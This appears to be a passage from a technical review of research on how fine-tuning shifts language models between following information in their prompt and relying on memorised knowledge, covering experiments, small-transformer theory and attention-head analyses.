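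This result is weaker evidence against an early peak than it sounds, because Wangsajaya and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 1,000 steps during supervised fine-tuning. Their settings imply batches of 128 examples, so the first checkpoint came after about 128,000 examples, or more than two full passes over Alpaca's 52,000. An early peak could have passed by then. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, is also small, and smaller models tend to hold weaker memories of facts, which leaves less for the context to compete with. Still, if it did peak early, it didn't fall far afterwards, since it was still following the context in at least 80% of cases, while Llama 2 had ended at around 35%.

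A model can also change which passages it follows while its average score stays steady. Wangsajaya and colleagues measured how well features of a passage predicted whether the model would use it. During supervised fine-tuning, the model began to favour shorter, more fluent passages with wording closer to the question's. Preference training then returned these preferences to roughly their original levels in the 1B model, but strengthened the preference for similar wording in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on different data. A clinic's guideline that uses different terms from the doctor's question might therefore lose influence during fine-tuning.

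### Base and instruct models in 2026

Other recent work compares finished instruct models with their base models. These comparisons can't show whether context-following peaked partway through tuning, but they do show whether the finished model follows its context more or less than the base model does.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of models with false facts in two forms. The short form was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The long form was a coherent passage with made-up supporting details. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

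| Model | Short form, base | Short form, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

With the short form, the instruct models followed the context 41 to 50 points less often than the base models. Refusals and other answers explain little of this gap. For Gemma, replies that matched neither answer rose from 0 to 48 out of 870 prompts, or about 5.5%. Pandere and colleagues see the change as sensible caution about unsupported claims, but note that it could also make a model distrust a genuine update that is stated briefly. One example would be "The dose is now 500 mg."

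The prompts may explain part of the drop. Pandere and colleagues gave base and instruct models the same text with no chat formatting, which made the comparison clean but tested the instruct models outside the setting they were trained for. The short prompts also favor repetition, and a base model may repeat a sentence just because repeated text is common in pretraining data. The larger chat models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed single false sentences far more often, so the rates of 22% to 37% in the table shouldn't be taken as typical of instruct models in use.

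The results for long passages are harder to reconcile with those of Goyal and colleagues, who also presented invented events in coherent passages. The results may differ partly because Pandere and colleagues' passages state the false answer three to five times and end with a direct question. Base models already scored 98% or more, so the test had little room to show a rise, and it may have been too easy to reveal a moderate fall.

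Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, used a different format and reached a similar but less uniform result. They took 3,462 facts and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways, from "Remember that London is the capital of France" to "My brother believes the capital of France is London". Each model then answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one, and counted as following the context only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. Du and colleagues kept only facts for which the model had answered both questions correctly without the false statement.

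Across Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, the instruct versions mostly followed false statements in their context no more often than the base versions did. In Llama 3 3B and 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the gap was widest for statements that varied in certainty, with words such as "definitely" or "might". Some of that gap could reflect better reading, since a claim that France's capital "might" be London warrants less weight. The instruct version of Qwen3 8B, however, agreed with the false statements 18.1% more than its base version did. Du and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning reduces context-following because it trains models to attend more closely to instructions in the context, but such training would seem to have the opposite effect.

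In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), instruction tuning made models less affected by added context on factual questions, but its effect on a survey of values was mixed. Statements placed in the context lowered the performance of three base models on factual questions by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, compared with 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5% for the instruct versions. On the survey, instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B more consistent and Gemma 2 9B less consistent.

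These results, like the mixed effects of post-training that Fouilhé and colleagues found, show that instruct models don't always follow their context less. They often follow it less when it contains a short false claim, but the size of the drop depends on the model family and the wording, and sometimes they follow it more.

### When fine-tuning increases context reliance

The choice of training data can make a model much more likely to follow its context. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, and only their relevance varied, with none, four or all eight coming from the right subject.

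Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the documents at test time supported the correct answer. They did worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents. The loss without documents persisted when Uzunoglu and colleagues used irrelevant documents to match the test format to the training format, so unfamiliar formatting doesn't explain it. These models had come to depend on useful text in the prompt. In a clinic, a new guideline would help such a model more, but a wrong document would do more harm.

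In a similar comparison for general instruction tuning, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) trained two versions of each model for three passes over the same data, one of them with relevant text placed before each response. Training with this text raised scores on a test of knowledge conflicts from 54.1 to 75.1 for Llama 2 7B, from 60.7 to 72.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.2 to 71.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Training directly on conflicts can also help. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on conflicts raised scores by 4.4 points over a matched control, while a form of preference training raised them by 36 to 60 points across five models.

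These gains don't necessarily contradict Goyal and colleagues' SQuAD run, in which context reliance fell even though every example had a passage. The later experiments compare finished models with each other, while Goyal and colleagues compared one model with its earlier self. A model trained with relevant documents could lose some context reliance after its peak and still finish well ahead of a model trained without them. The kind of question probably matters too, because a model needs the documents more for hard exam questions than for questions it can already answer. Goyal and colleagues' perplexity filter is based on the same distinction.

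## Why would reliance on context rise and then fall?

Examples that a model can answer from memory seem to cause the fall in context reliance, but they are in the training data from the start, while reliance is still rising. Goyal and colleagues argue that the fall comes later because different examples have the most influence at different stages of training. Early on, the model does badly on examples that it can't answer without their context, and correcting those errors teaches it to use the context. Once it handles them better, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples that it can also answer from memory, and training on these makes it rely more on what it learned in pretraining. Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a very small transformer.

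### A transformer with one layer

That transformer has a single attention head and no MLP. It takes three tokens, [context, subject, relation], such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital], and outputs its answer at the last position. The context token is the answer, so using the context means copying that token. Some training examples omit it, leaving [Thailand, capital].

The model gives every possible answer a logit, a score that it then converts into a probability. The logits are a weighted sum:

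logits = c × v(context) + s × v(subject) + r × v(relation)

Here c, s and r are attention weights that add up to 1, and each v lists the scores that a token would contribute if it received all the attention. The list for "Bangkok" favours the answer Bangkok because the head can copy. The list for "Thailand" also favours Bangkok, because pretraining stored that fact. The value matrix determines these lists and so holds the model's parametric knowledge. The key-query matrix determines how attention divides between context and subject.

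Goyal and colleagues sort the fine-tuning data into three types:

- **Context-critical examples (C).** The model has no stored answer for the subject, so only the context helps.
- **Examples with a redundant context (C+S).** The context and the stored fact both support the right answer, and the stored fact supports it more strongly.
- **Recall examples (S).** These have no context and require a fact from memory.

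### How the gradient changes direction

Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. That direction is the negative gradient. If the model ignores the relation token, one example pushes attention towards the context by an amount proportional to

c × s × (1 − p) × (context's logit − subject's logit)

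where p is the probability of the right answer, and the two logits are the scores that v(context) and v(subject) give to that answer. The push towards the subject has the same size and the opposite sign. (One line of the paper's appendix swaps the two signs, but the proof uses them correctly.) Context-critical examples therefore push attention towards the context, and examples with a redundant context push it towards the subject.

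Suppose there are 100 possible answers and attention starts evenly split between the context and the stored fact. The context alone would give the right answer a 20% probability, and a stored fact alone would give it 50%. In a context-critical example, the right answer's probability p starts at about 5% and its logit from the context is 3.2 higher than its logit from memory, so the last two factors multiply to about 3.1. In an example where the context is redundant, p starts at 33% and the context's logit is 1.4 lower than memory's, so the product is about −0.9. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, the net push is towards the context.

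Proposition 1 describes what happens over two steps. Let P be the push towards a component that all context tokens share, and Q the push towards a component that all subject tokens share. In the paper's symbols, P = θCᵀ(−∇L)φ(r) and Q = θSᵀ(−∇L)φ(r), where θC and θS are the shared components, ∇L is the gradient for the key-query matrix and φ(r) is the vector for the relation token. If training changes only the key-query matrix, and the data includes at least as many C as C+S examples, then for some learning rate

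P > 0 > Q at step 0, and P < 0 < Q at step 1.

The shared components let the effect spread beyond the training examples. A push towards "Bangkok" also raises attention to other context tokens, including ones that never appeared in fine-tuning. Similarly, a push towards "Thailand" raises attention to other subjects. This fits the finding that Llama 2's answers about capitals shifted towards memory even after the researchers removed countries and capitals from the training data.

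The proof also assumes that attention starts equally divided between context and subject, that each subject appears once with its own answer, and that examples of the same type are equally strong. Even under these assumptions, the early rise isn't guaranteed. According to the appendix, context-critical examples always start with the stronger push, but this is false for some values that the assumptions allow. If the context alone would give the right answer a probability of 4% and the stored fact would give it 99%, the two products are about 1.4 and −2.6, and the first step already favours the subject. A model that is weak at copying from context and very strong at recalling facts might therefore skip the rise.

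The later reversal depends on the learning rate. In the proof, the first step is so large that attention on the context overshoots, and the second step corrects it. The learning rate in the proof also grows with the number of training examples. With many small steps and a single shared level of attention, the model would approach the level with the lowest loss and stay there. Llama 2's context reliance could rise and then fall gradually only if something else changed more slowly during training.

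### Turning context into memory

Reliance on context may fall because the model memorises answers during fine-tuning. Proposition 3 allows the value matrix to train and considers a context-critical example. After one training step, the probability q that v(subject) alone gives to the answer in the context rises (q₁ > q₀). The model has begun to store the answer it was supposed to read, so the context-critical example gradually turns into one with a redundant context. Repeated passes over the same data should increase this effect. Memorisation can't be the main cause of the fall in every run, though, because Llama 2's context reliance barely dropped when Goyal and colleagues trained it only on examples that were hard to answer without their context.

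Under Proposition 2, adding a recall example that the model has already memorised raises Q at step 0 and leaves P unchanged. Training on questions with no document therefore also moves attention towards the subject. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on a mix of guideline passages and quiz questions about well-known drugs would be adding to this shift.

Theorem 1 applies the result to a knowledge conflict. Let M be the context answer's share of the probability that the model gives to the two answers:

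M = p(context answer) / [p(context answer) + p(learned answer)]

Under the conditions of Proposition 1, M₁ > M₀ and M₁ > M₂, so the share is higher after the first step than before it or after the second. The proposition doesn't establish how M₂ compares with M₀, so a model could finish with a higher or lower share than it started with. Llama 2 finished with a slightly higher share.

A small change in attention can change this share a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the logit for the new ceftriaxone dose in the context, 500 mg, is 4 times the attention on the context, and the logit for the old dose the model learned, 250 mg, is 6 times the attention on the subject.

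| Stage of fine-tuning | Attention on context | Attention on subject | Logit for 500 mg | Logit for 250 mg | Share for 500 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5% |
| Peak | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 73% |
| Later | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 27% |

The context answer is the more likely one only when the context gets more than 60% of the attention. Between the peak and the later stage, only the division of attention changes. The multipliers stay at 4 and 6, meaning the model copies as well as it did at the peak and knows the old dose no better.

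Goyal and colleagues saw attention to the context, averaged over all layers, rise and then fall when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca. This is consistent with the theory, but they caution that it doesn't prove the same mechanism caused the fall in a model with dozens of layers. In a deep network, earlier layers copy information from the context into the vectors at other positions, so a later head that attends to the subject may be picking up what the passage said about it.

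### In-context learning also fades in small transformers

Researchers had already seen a similar rise and fall in small transformers trained from scratch. They studied in-context learning, where a model solves a task using examples in the prompt, and in-weights learning, where it uses associations stored in its weights.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a 12-layer model eight labelled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight images belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 classes.

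To find out which the model was doing, they relabelled the characters at random as 0 or 1. This made memorised labels useless, so only a model that used the examples could beat 50%. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, even as the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, while these ran for up to 50 million.

Copying was enough to answer every training sequence, so it isn't obvious why the model stopped doing it. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that attention nearly always leaves a little weight on examples other than the matching one, which would let memorised labels reach a slightly lower loss than copying.

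They also found signs that the two methods compete for space inside the model. Wider models, which have longer internal vectors, kept in-context learning for longer. When the researchers trained models on tasks that only one method could solve, extra width consistently helped memorisation but not in-context learning. Width therefore probably preserved in-context learning by leaving more room for both methods. A penalty on large weights stopped in-context learning from fading over the period they tested. It reduced fading when they applied it to the MLPs or to the part that processed the images, but not when they applied it to attention alone, which suggests that it works by making memorisation harder.

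### Why the fading skill appears at all

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, investigated why a model that ends up memorising would rely on context first. They used a two-layer transformer with only attention heads. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to label. Their most useful test swapped the two labels so that the prompt contradicted the model's training, much like a knowledge conflict. At first the model followed the prompt almost every time, but by the end it almost always gave the label from training.

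The model ended up with a hybrid method. It used its memory to decide which label belonged to the character, but the label had to be somewhere in the prompt for the model to copy. When the right label was missing, the model did barely better than chance. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

Both methods used the same second layer, which copied a label to the output, but they differed in the first layer. During in-context learning, the first layer's heads attended to the previous token, which tied each label to the character before it. Later they attended to the label itself, and the character before it no longer mattered. The researchers checked this by combining weights from different points in training. Reliance on context still rose and fell when they used the second layer from the end of the run, but the model's behaviour stopped changing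 when they froze the first layer at a chosen point.

The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears early. When the labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, the model got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it a second layer from a model that had ended up with the hybrid method. The slower hybrid method thus helped build the second layer that in-context learning needed, while the two methods competed for the first layer. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

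They reproduced the pattern with a simple loss function:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid method. Both depend on two shared vectors, but only E₁ depends on the vector a, and only E₂ depends on the vector d. If μ is positive, some loss remains even when in-context learning is perfect, and α penalises having both a and d. With 20 numbers in a and 160 in d, a forms first, then shrinks back to zero as d catches up.

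If μ is zero, the faster method remains dominant. To test this prediction, the researchers made the matching image in the prompt identical to the one the model had to label, which removed the difficulty of matching two different drawings. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer one.

This is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' SQuAD run, in which context reliance fell although every passage contained the answer word for word. The prompt in the character experiment had always contained the answer, and the exact match was between the question and the example. SQuAD's questions often use different wording from the passage, so finding the relevant sentence remains difficult.

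### Common items go into the weights first

Some words and facts appear often in real text and others rarely, and a model may treat them differently. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dual Process Learning*, using checkpoints saved during the pretraining of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. They trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors whether a word was a noun or an adjective. Then they gave the model sentences such as "The happy is dog", where the position of "happy" suggests a noun but its usual role suggests an adjective.

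Over training, the vectors came to reflect a word's usual role more than its position. The benefit of context faded for all words, but sooner for common ones. The researchers also replaced the words with random vectors, which carry no stored meaning, so position was the only clue. Accuracy on these jumped early in training and then fell to chance.

In an artificial version of the task, a more uneven distribution of words made the model rely more on memory for common words and more on context for rare ones. When the distribution was very uneven, the model eventually failed on rare words too, because it had neither memorised them nor kept the ability to work them out from context. The weight penalty that had helped Singh, Chan and colleagues didn't prevent this.

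Resetting the model's word vectors every 1,000 steps preserved its ability to handle new words from context. If the resets stopped after a while, the model could also memorise common words, a combination that Anand and colleagues call dual process learning. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps while temporarily replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors. It became much better at simple logical arguments containing unknown words, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it poor at them. This is a small demonstration, but it involves fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

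Frequency also seems to matter in knowledge conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models tend to stick to memorised answers more for frequently mentioned entities, but the effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, offer a mathematical reason for the difference between common and rare items. In their simplified model, a gate chooses between memory and context separately for each input, according to which has the lower expected error. After N examples of an item with K possible labels, memory's excess error is roughly

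(K − 1)/2 × log(N)/N

With ten labels, that is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The error from copying doesn't shrink like this if the context contains irrelevant labels, so memory eventually becomes more accurate than copying, and sooner for common items. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open the case where both methods could do equally well, which Singh, Chan and colleagues studied.

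An item-by-item gate also would not easily explain the shift in Llama 2's answers about capitals, because fine-tuning gave the model no further examples of those facts. The shared components in Goyal and colleagues' theory explain the shift better.

### Competition between algorithms

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a rule that gives the probability of each next symbol based only on the current one. The competing methods for this task can be written down exactly. The model could use the sequence to identify which training chain produced it (retrieval), or estimate the probabilities directly from the sequence (inference). Either method could count single symbols or pairs of adjacent symbols, which makes four algorithms.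 Only inference from pairs works well on a new chain.

At each stage of training, the researchers approximated the model's predictions with a weighted average of the four algorithms. With 64 chains in the training set, inference from pairs became dominant, and then, after about 1,000 steps, retrieval from pairs slowly replaced it. Retrieval was more accurate than inference on the training chains but less accurate on new ones.

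In their key test, Park and colleagues fitted weights only to the training chains, and those weights predicted performance on new chains, including the decline. This is stronger evidence than a matching pair of curves, because they made the prediction without using the new chains.

The effect of model size is less clear. Park and colleagues found that a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference from pairs appeared, probably because it memorised chains faster. But Singh, Chan and colleagues had earlier found that greater width preserved in-context learning. A wider model has more room for both methods but is better at memorising, and which effect matters more seems to depend on the task.

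Researchers also disagree about whether competition is the right description. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes the fading to a trade-off between a solution's complexity and its loss. It reports fading even in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads, so a conflict over those heads can't be the whole explanation. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) goes further and treats the general solution as an unfinished version of the memorised one. On this account, the model moves towards the memorised solution throughout training, and a rough approximation of it happens to work on new tasks.

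The order can also reverse. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) studies a simplified version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, on a task that memory can only partly solve. When gating started strong, the model first relied on memory and only later recovered in-context learning. When it started weak, the model quickly learned to use the context. Longer training therefore moves the model towards whichever method gives the lower loss on the training data, which is not always memory, and the initial gating strength affects how it gets there.

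### How far the comparison holds for fine-tuning

This dependence on the training data carries over best to language models. When the context and the stored fact support the same answer, the model can rely on memory during training without penalty, and the problem appears only when they disagree. This is true of both a character-labelling task and an instruction collection. Goyal and colleagues' filtering experiments support the link.

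The explanation for why in-context learning appears is harder to apply to fine-tuning. A pretrained model can already copy from its prompt and recall facts, so fine-tuning doesn't have to build either ability from scratch. The early rise in Llama 2's context reliance could come from learning when to use the context, or from getting used to the format of instructions. The timescales are also very different. Llama 2's context reliance peaked within one pass over the data, while Singh, Chan and colleagues trained their models for millions of steps.

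The answers from memory also differ. The two-layer model's hybrid method could choose only between labels in the prompt. When Llama 2 is given a biography altered to say that Enrico Fermi painted the Mona Lisa and still answers "Leonardo da Vinci", the name comes from its weights, because the biography doesn't contain it. Losing in-context learning also differs from ignoring a document, since a model might still learn a new labelling scheme from examples while ignoring a passage that contradicts a well-known fact.

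Chan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about pretrained models. They found that fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data could reduce its in-context learning, though their experiment doesn't show the same rise and fall.

Uzunoglu and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents during training shifted the gradient away from the MLPs, which researchers often associate with stored facts, and towards attention. Their interventions indicated that this shift made the model rely more on its context. The result supports the idea that attention and stored knowledge are alternative ways to reduce the loss. But the study compares models trained on different documents, whereas Goyal and colleagues' theory is about how the balance changes within a single training run. Testing that theory would require measuring how much each type of example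 contributes to the gradient at each step of training a full-sized model.

Context and memory can also work together, but a model in which the context token is always the answer can't represent this. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, analysed a one-layer transformer with a ready-made store of facts. The prompt contains pairs such as a country and its capital, and the model has to infer the relation from them and then look up the answer for a new country. They proved that fine-tuning produces an attention pattern that solves this task, and that the number of examples needed grows very slowly with the number of stored facts. In this setting, attending more to the context helps the model use its memory. A clinic's chatbot does something similar when the prompt describes a patient and the chatbot has to supply the medical knowledge.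 Fine-tuning on such cases could improve its use of context without making it more likely to accept a new dose given in the prompt.

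## Does fine-tuning remove the ability to use context, or only turn it down?

A model that follows its context less after fine-tuning may have become worse at extracting information from it, or it may extract information as well as before but rely on it less when answering. The difference matters to anyone who can change the prompt but not the weights, because a different prompt might restore an ability that is still there, while a lost ability would need more training. Most of the evidence suggests that the ability survives, although much of that evidence comes from small models or from tests of stored facts.

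### Retrieval that recovers without the chat template

Chat models learn from conversations formatted with a chat template, which marks where each user and assistant turn begins. Wang, Bai, Peng and Hsieh reported in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that instruction tuning made several open models worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. They also tested whether the template was responsible by running eight instruct models with and without it and comparing them with their base versions.

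The worst-affected model reproduced 100% of the hidden sentence's key words before instruction tuning. After tuning, it reproduced 84.7% with the template and 99.3% without it. The tuned model's weights were the same in both conditions, so tuning can't have erased its ability to find the sentence. Another model recovered only partly, scoring 98.9% before tuning, 91.5% after tuning with the template, and 96.1% without it.

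Wang and colleagues suspected that tuning had trained the models to attend less to text marked as the user's. In each model, they chose the attention head in a middle layer that attended most to the user's text when there was no template. They measured where this head attended as the model produced the first token of its answer. With the template, its attention shifted from the user's text towards the opening words of the assistant's reply, which the researchers had supplied.

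Attention dropped in every model, including some that still found the sentence every time, so losing some attention doesn't always cause a failure. Some drop was also likely because the head was chosen for its high score in one condition, so it would tend to score lower in another.

A better test is to restore attention to the user's text and see whether retrieval improves. Wang and colleagues multiplied the attention on everything else by a number α between 0 and 1, then rescaled the total to 1. If 60% of a head's attention is on the user's text and α is 0.5, the other 40% shrinks to 20%, and the user's share becomes 60/80, or 75%. They tried this on two Llama 2 chat models, using the hidden-sentence test and two sets of reading questions, QuAC and DROP. QuAC mostly requires finding a passage, while DROP also requires adding, counting or sorting what the passage contains.

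| Test | Model | With template | With template and steering | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | Llama 2 7B | 99.17 | 99.35 | 99.75 |
| Hidden sentence | Llama 2 13B | 92.07 | 93.75 | 95.78 |
| QuAC | Llama 2 7B | 22.20 | 22.20 | – |
| QuAC | Llama 2 13B | 18.60 | 19.00 | – |
| DROP | Llama 2 7B | 44.22 | 44.16 | – |
| DROP | Llama 2 13B | 46.20 | 45.84 | – |

For the 13B model, steering closed a little under half of the gap that the template had caused. That figure may overstate the benefit, because Wang and colleagues chose the best α for each model using the same hidden-sentence test. DROP scores fell by only 0.06 and 0.36 points, which is weak evidence for their interpretation that forcing attention onto the user's text harms other skills. They acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the bias.

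The template could also explain part of the fall that Goyal and colleagues saw in Llama 2 during context-parametric inversion, because they applied an instruction template whenever they tested a model. Testing the same checkpoints without it would show how large that part is. The template can't account for every drop, since Pandere and colleagues used none and still found that instruct models followed short false claims far less than base models did.

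### Earlier cases of abilities that came back

Researchers had already found that abilities can survive fine-tuning that seems to remove them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning made a model almost completely stop writing stories with a twist, but a little training in the opposite direction brought them back. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors could still detect the relevant information. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result after training models on random labels to make them forget a skill, and describes it as shallow forgetting.

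*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems in AI safety, credits Kotha and colleagues (2023) with showing that specialised prompts can recover tasks a fine-tuned model seems to have forgotten. Wang and colleagues' finding is similar, since removing the chat template also changes the prompt but not the weights.

Other recoveries needed more training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then how to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. After they briefly retrained it on half of the original people, its accuracy on the other half returned to at least 96%. The model must have retained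 the facts but stopped using them to answer questions.

Some forgetting is real, however. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) saw both real and apparent forgetting in a single training run. They taught a model two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those in only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that set, and then slowly declined.

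Their explanation is that early updates push the internal vectors for all the old facts in the same direction. This favours the new answers but leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts, training reverses the shared shift, and the model can recall the old answers again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and don't reverse. When Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model, its recall of old facts improved.

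These experiments are about stored facts and skills, so they can only suggest how fine-tuning might affect the use of context. If context use follows the same pattern, a clinic's chatbot might at first still be able to use a pasted guideline but do so less often, and after much longer fine-tuning it could become worse at reading one.

Rewording a prompt can also change whether a model answers from its context or its training. Fouilhé and colleagues told models that the capital of Poland was London, and did the same for many other countries. When then asked "What is the capital of Poland?", the post-trained Qwen3 14B never gave the capital it had learned in training. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the learned capital in 95% of cases. Both answers were available to the model throughout, so a change measured with one wording may show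 how fine-tuning altered the response to that wording, and little about what the model can do.

### Heads that favour context and heads that favour memory

If the ability to use context survives tuning, the parts of the model responsible for it should still be there. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin and colleagues looked for those parts with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They switched off connections in GPT-2 XL one group at a time and watched how the answer changed. In the later layers, the final position took the model's stored information about the country from "France" in the false sentence and copied the false answer from "Rome."

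Jin and colleagues found that models recall stored answers mainly through one set of attention heads, which they called memory heads, and copy from the prompt mainly through another, which they called context heads. Across eight models, switching off selected context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on average. Switching off memory heads raised the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

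Since many heads do some of both, Pandere and colleagues gave each head a score:

score = (pull towards context − pull towards memory) / (size of context pull + size of memory pull)

A pure context head scores +1 and a pure memory head scores −1. A head that pulls towards the context answer with strength 3 and towards the learned answer with strength 1 scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5.

### The same heads before and after tuning

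Pandere and colleagues compared these heads in the base and instruct versions of their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Tuning had made the models much less likely to follow one-sentence falsehoods, but had far less effect on how often they followed coherent passages. Either different heads resolved conflicts between training and context after tuning, or the same heads still did so with a different balance between the two.

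To decide, the researchers ranked heads by how much a small change in each one's output would move the model between the context answer and the learned answer. They then compared the top heads in the two versions using Jaccard overlap:

overlap = heads on both lists / heads on either list

Overlap is the number of heads that two top-ten lists share, divided by the number of different heads across both lists. Lists with eight heads in common therefore have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, while two lists drawn at random would rarely share more than one head. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would mean tuning had kept the same heads and one below 0.3 would mean it had replaced them. The average overlap across context heads and memory heads was 0.82 for Gemma, 0.74 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen.

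Qwen barely reached the threshold, and its memory heads alone fell below it, at 0.54. But most heads that stayed important kept their roles, with only two or three per family switching between favouring context and favouring memory. The important heads also stayed in the upper half of the network.

The evidence that tuning keeps the same connections between heads is weaker than the evidence that it keeps the same heads. The overlap among the 50 most important connections was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, and the last two fall between the thresholds. The overlap also depends on how many connections are compared. It was 0.67 in all three families for the top ten connections, and no higher than 0.47 in any family for the top thousand.

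A head can rank as important without affecting the answer, so Pandere and colleagues changed the heads' outputs directly. They amplified the output of the top context heads, replaced it with its average, or set it to zero, and did the same to the top memory heads. Before each test, they predicted whether the model would follow the context more or less, and all 36 predictions (six interventions on six models) were right. The table shows roughly how often each model followed a one-sentence falsehood before and after they replaced the output of its top five context heads with an average.

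| Model | Base, intact | Base, heads suppressed | Instruct, intact | Instruct, heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65% | 24% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% | 4% | 37% | 3% |

Doing the same to five random heads from the same layers changed the rate by no more than 3 points on average. The drops are smaller in the instruct models, but those models started from lower rates. In relative terms, Llama's rate fell by 46% in the base model and 38% in the instruct model.

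The researchers' odds for the 36 correct predictions overstate the evidence because they treat each prediction as an independent coin flip. Replacing a head's output with an average is nearly the same test as setting it to zero, and each instruct model is a modified copy of its base model, so the predictions are not independent. Memory heads also had weaker effects. In both versions of Llama, suppressing them had no larger effect than the most extreme of ten random choices.

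Even so, these results would be hard to explain if tuning had built a new mechanism, because the important heads would then differ between the two versions about as much as random lists do. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning turned the existing heads up or down. They didn't test whether restoring the old balance would bring back the old behaviour, which would be stronger evidence. One test would be to give the instruct model's context heads their outputs from the base model and see whether the rate climbs back towards 65% or more.

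The study has other limits. All three pairs are small, and the method required single-token answers, which excluded every question about authors and company founders. Between 61% and 70% of the remaining prompts were about which sport an athlete plays. Pandere and colleagues also used only published models, so they can't say which data or stage of tuning caused the change.

### A switch that also works in untuned models

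Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found support for the same conclusion with a different method and larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that recorded which instruction the model had received. To use this direction as a switch, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the model's internal vector along the direction to a fixed value:

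new vector = old vector − its part along u + c × u

Here u is the direction, and c is 6 for context or −6 for memory. A question counted as correct only if the model gave the context's answer when c was 6 and the learned answer when c was −6. The fine-tuned model got 83% right this way, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction.

The same direction worked in models that had not had this fine-tuning. The ordinary instruct model reached 73%, and the base model did better than the fine-tuned one when its prompt included ten worked examples. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to use a direction that pretraining had already created. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

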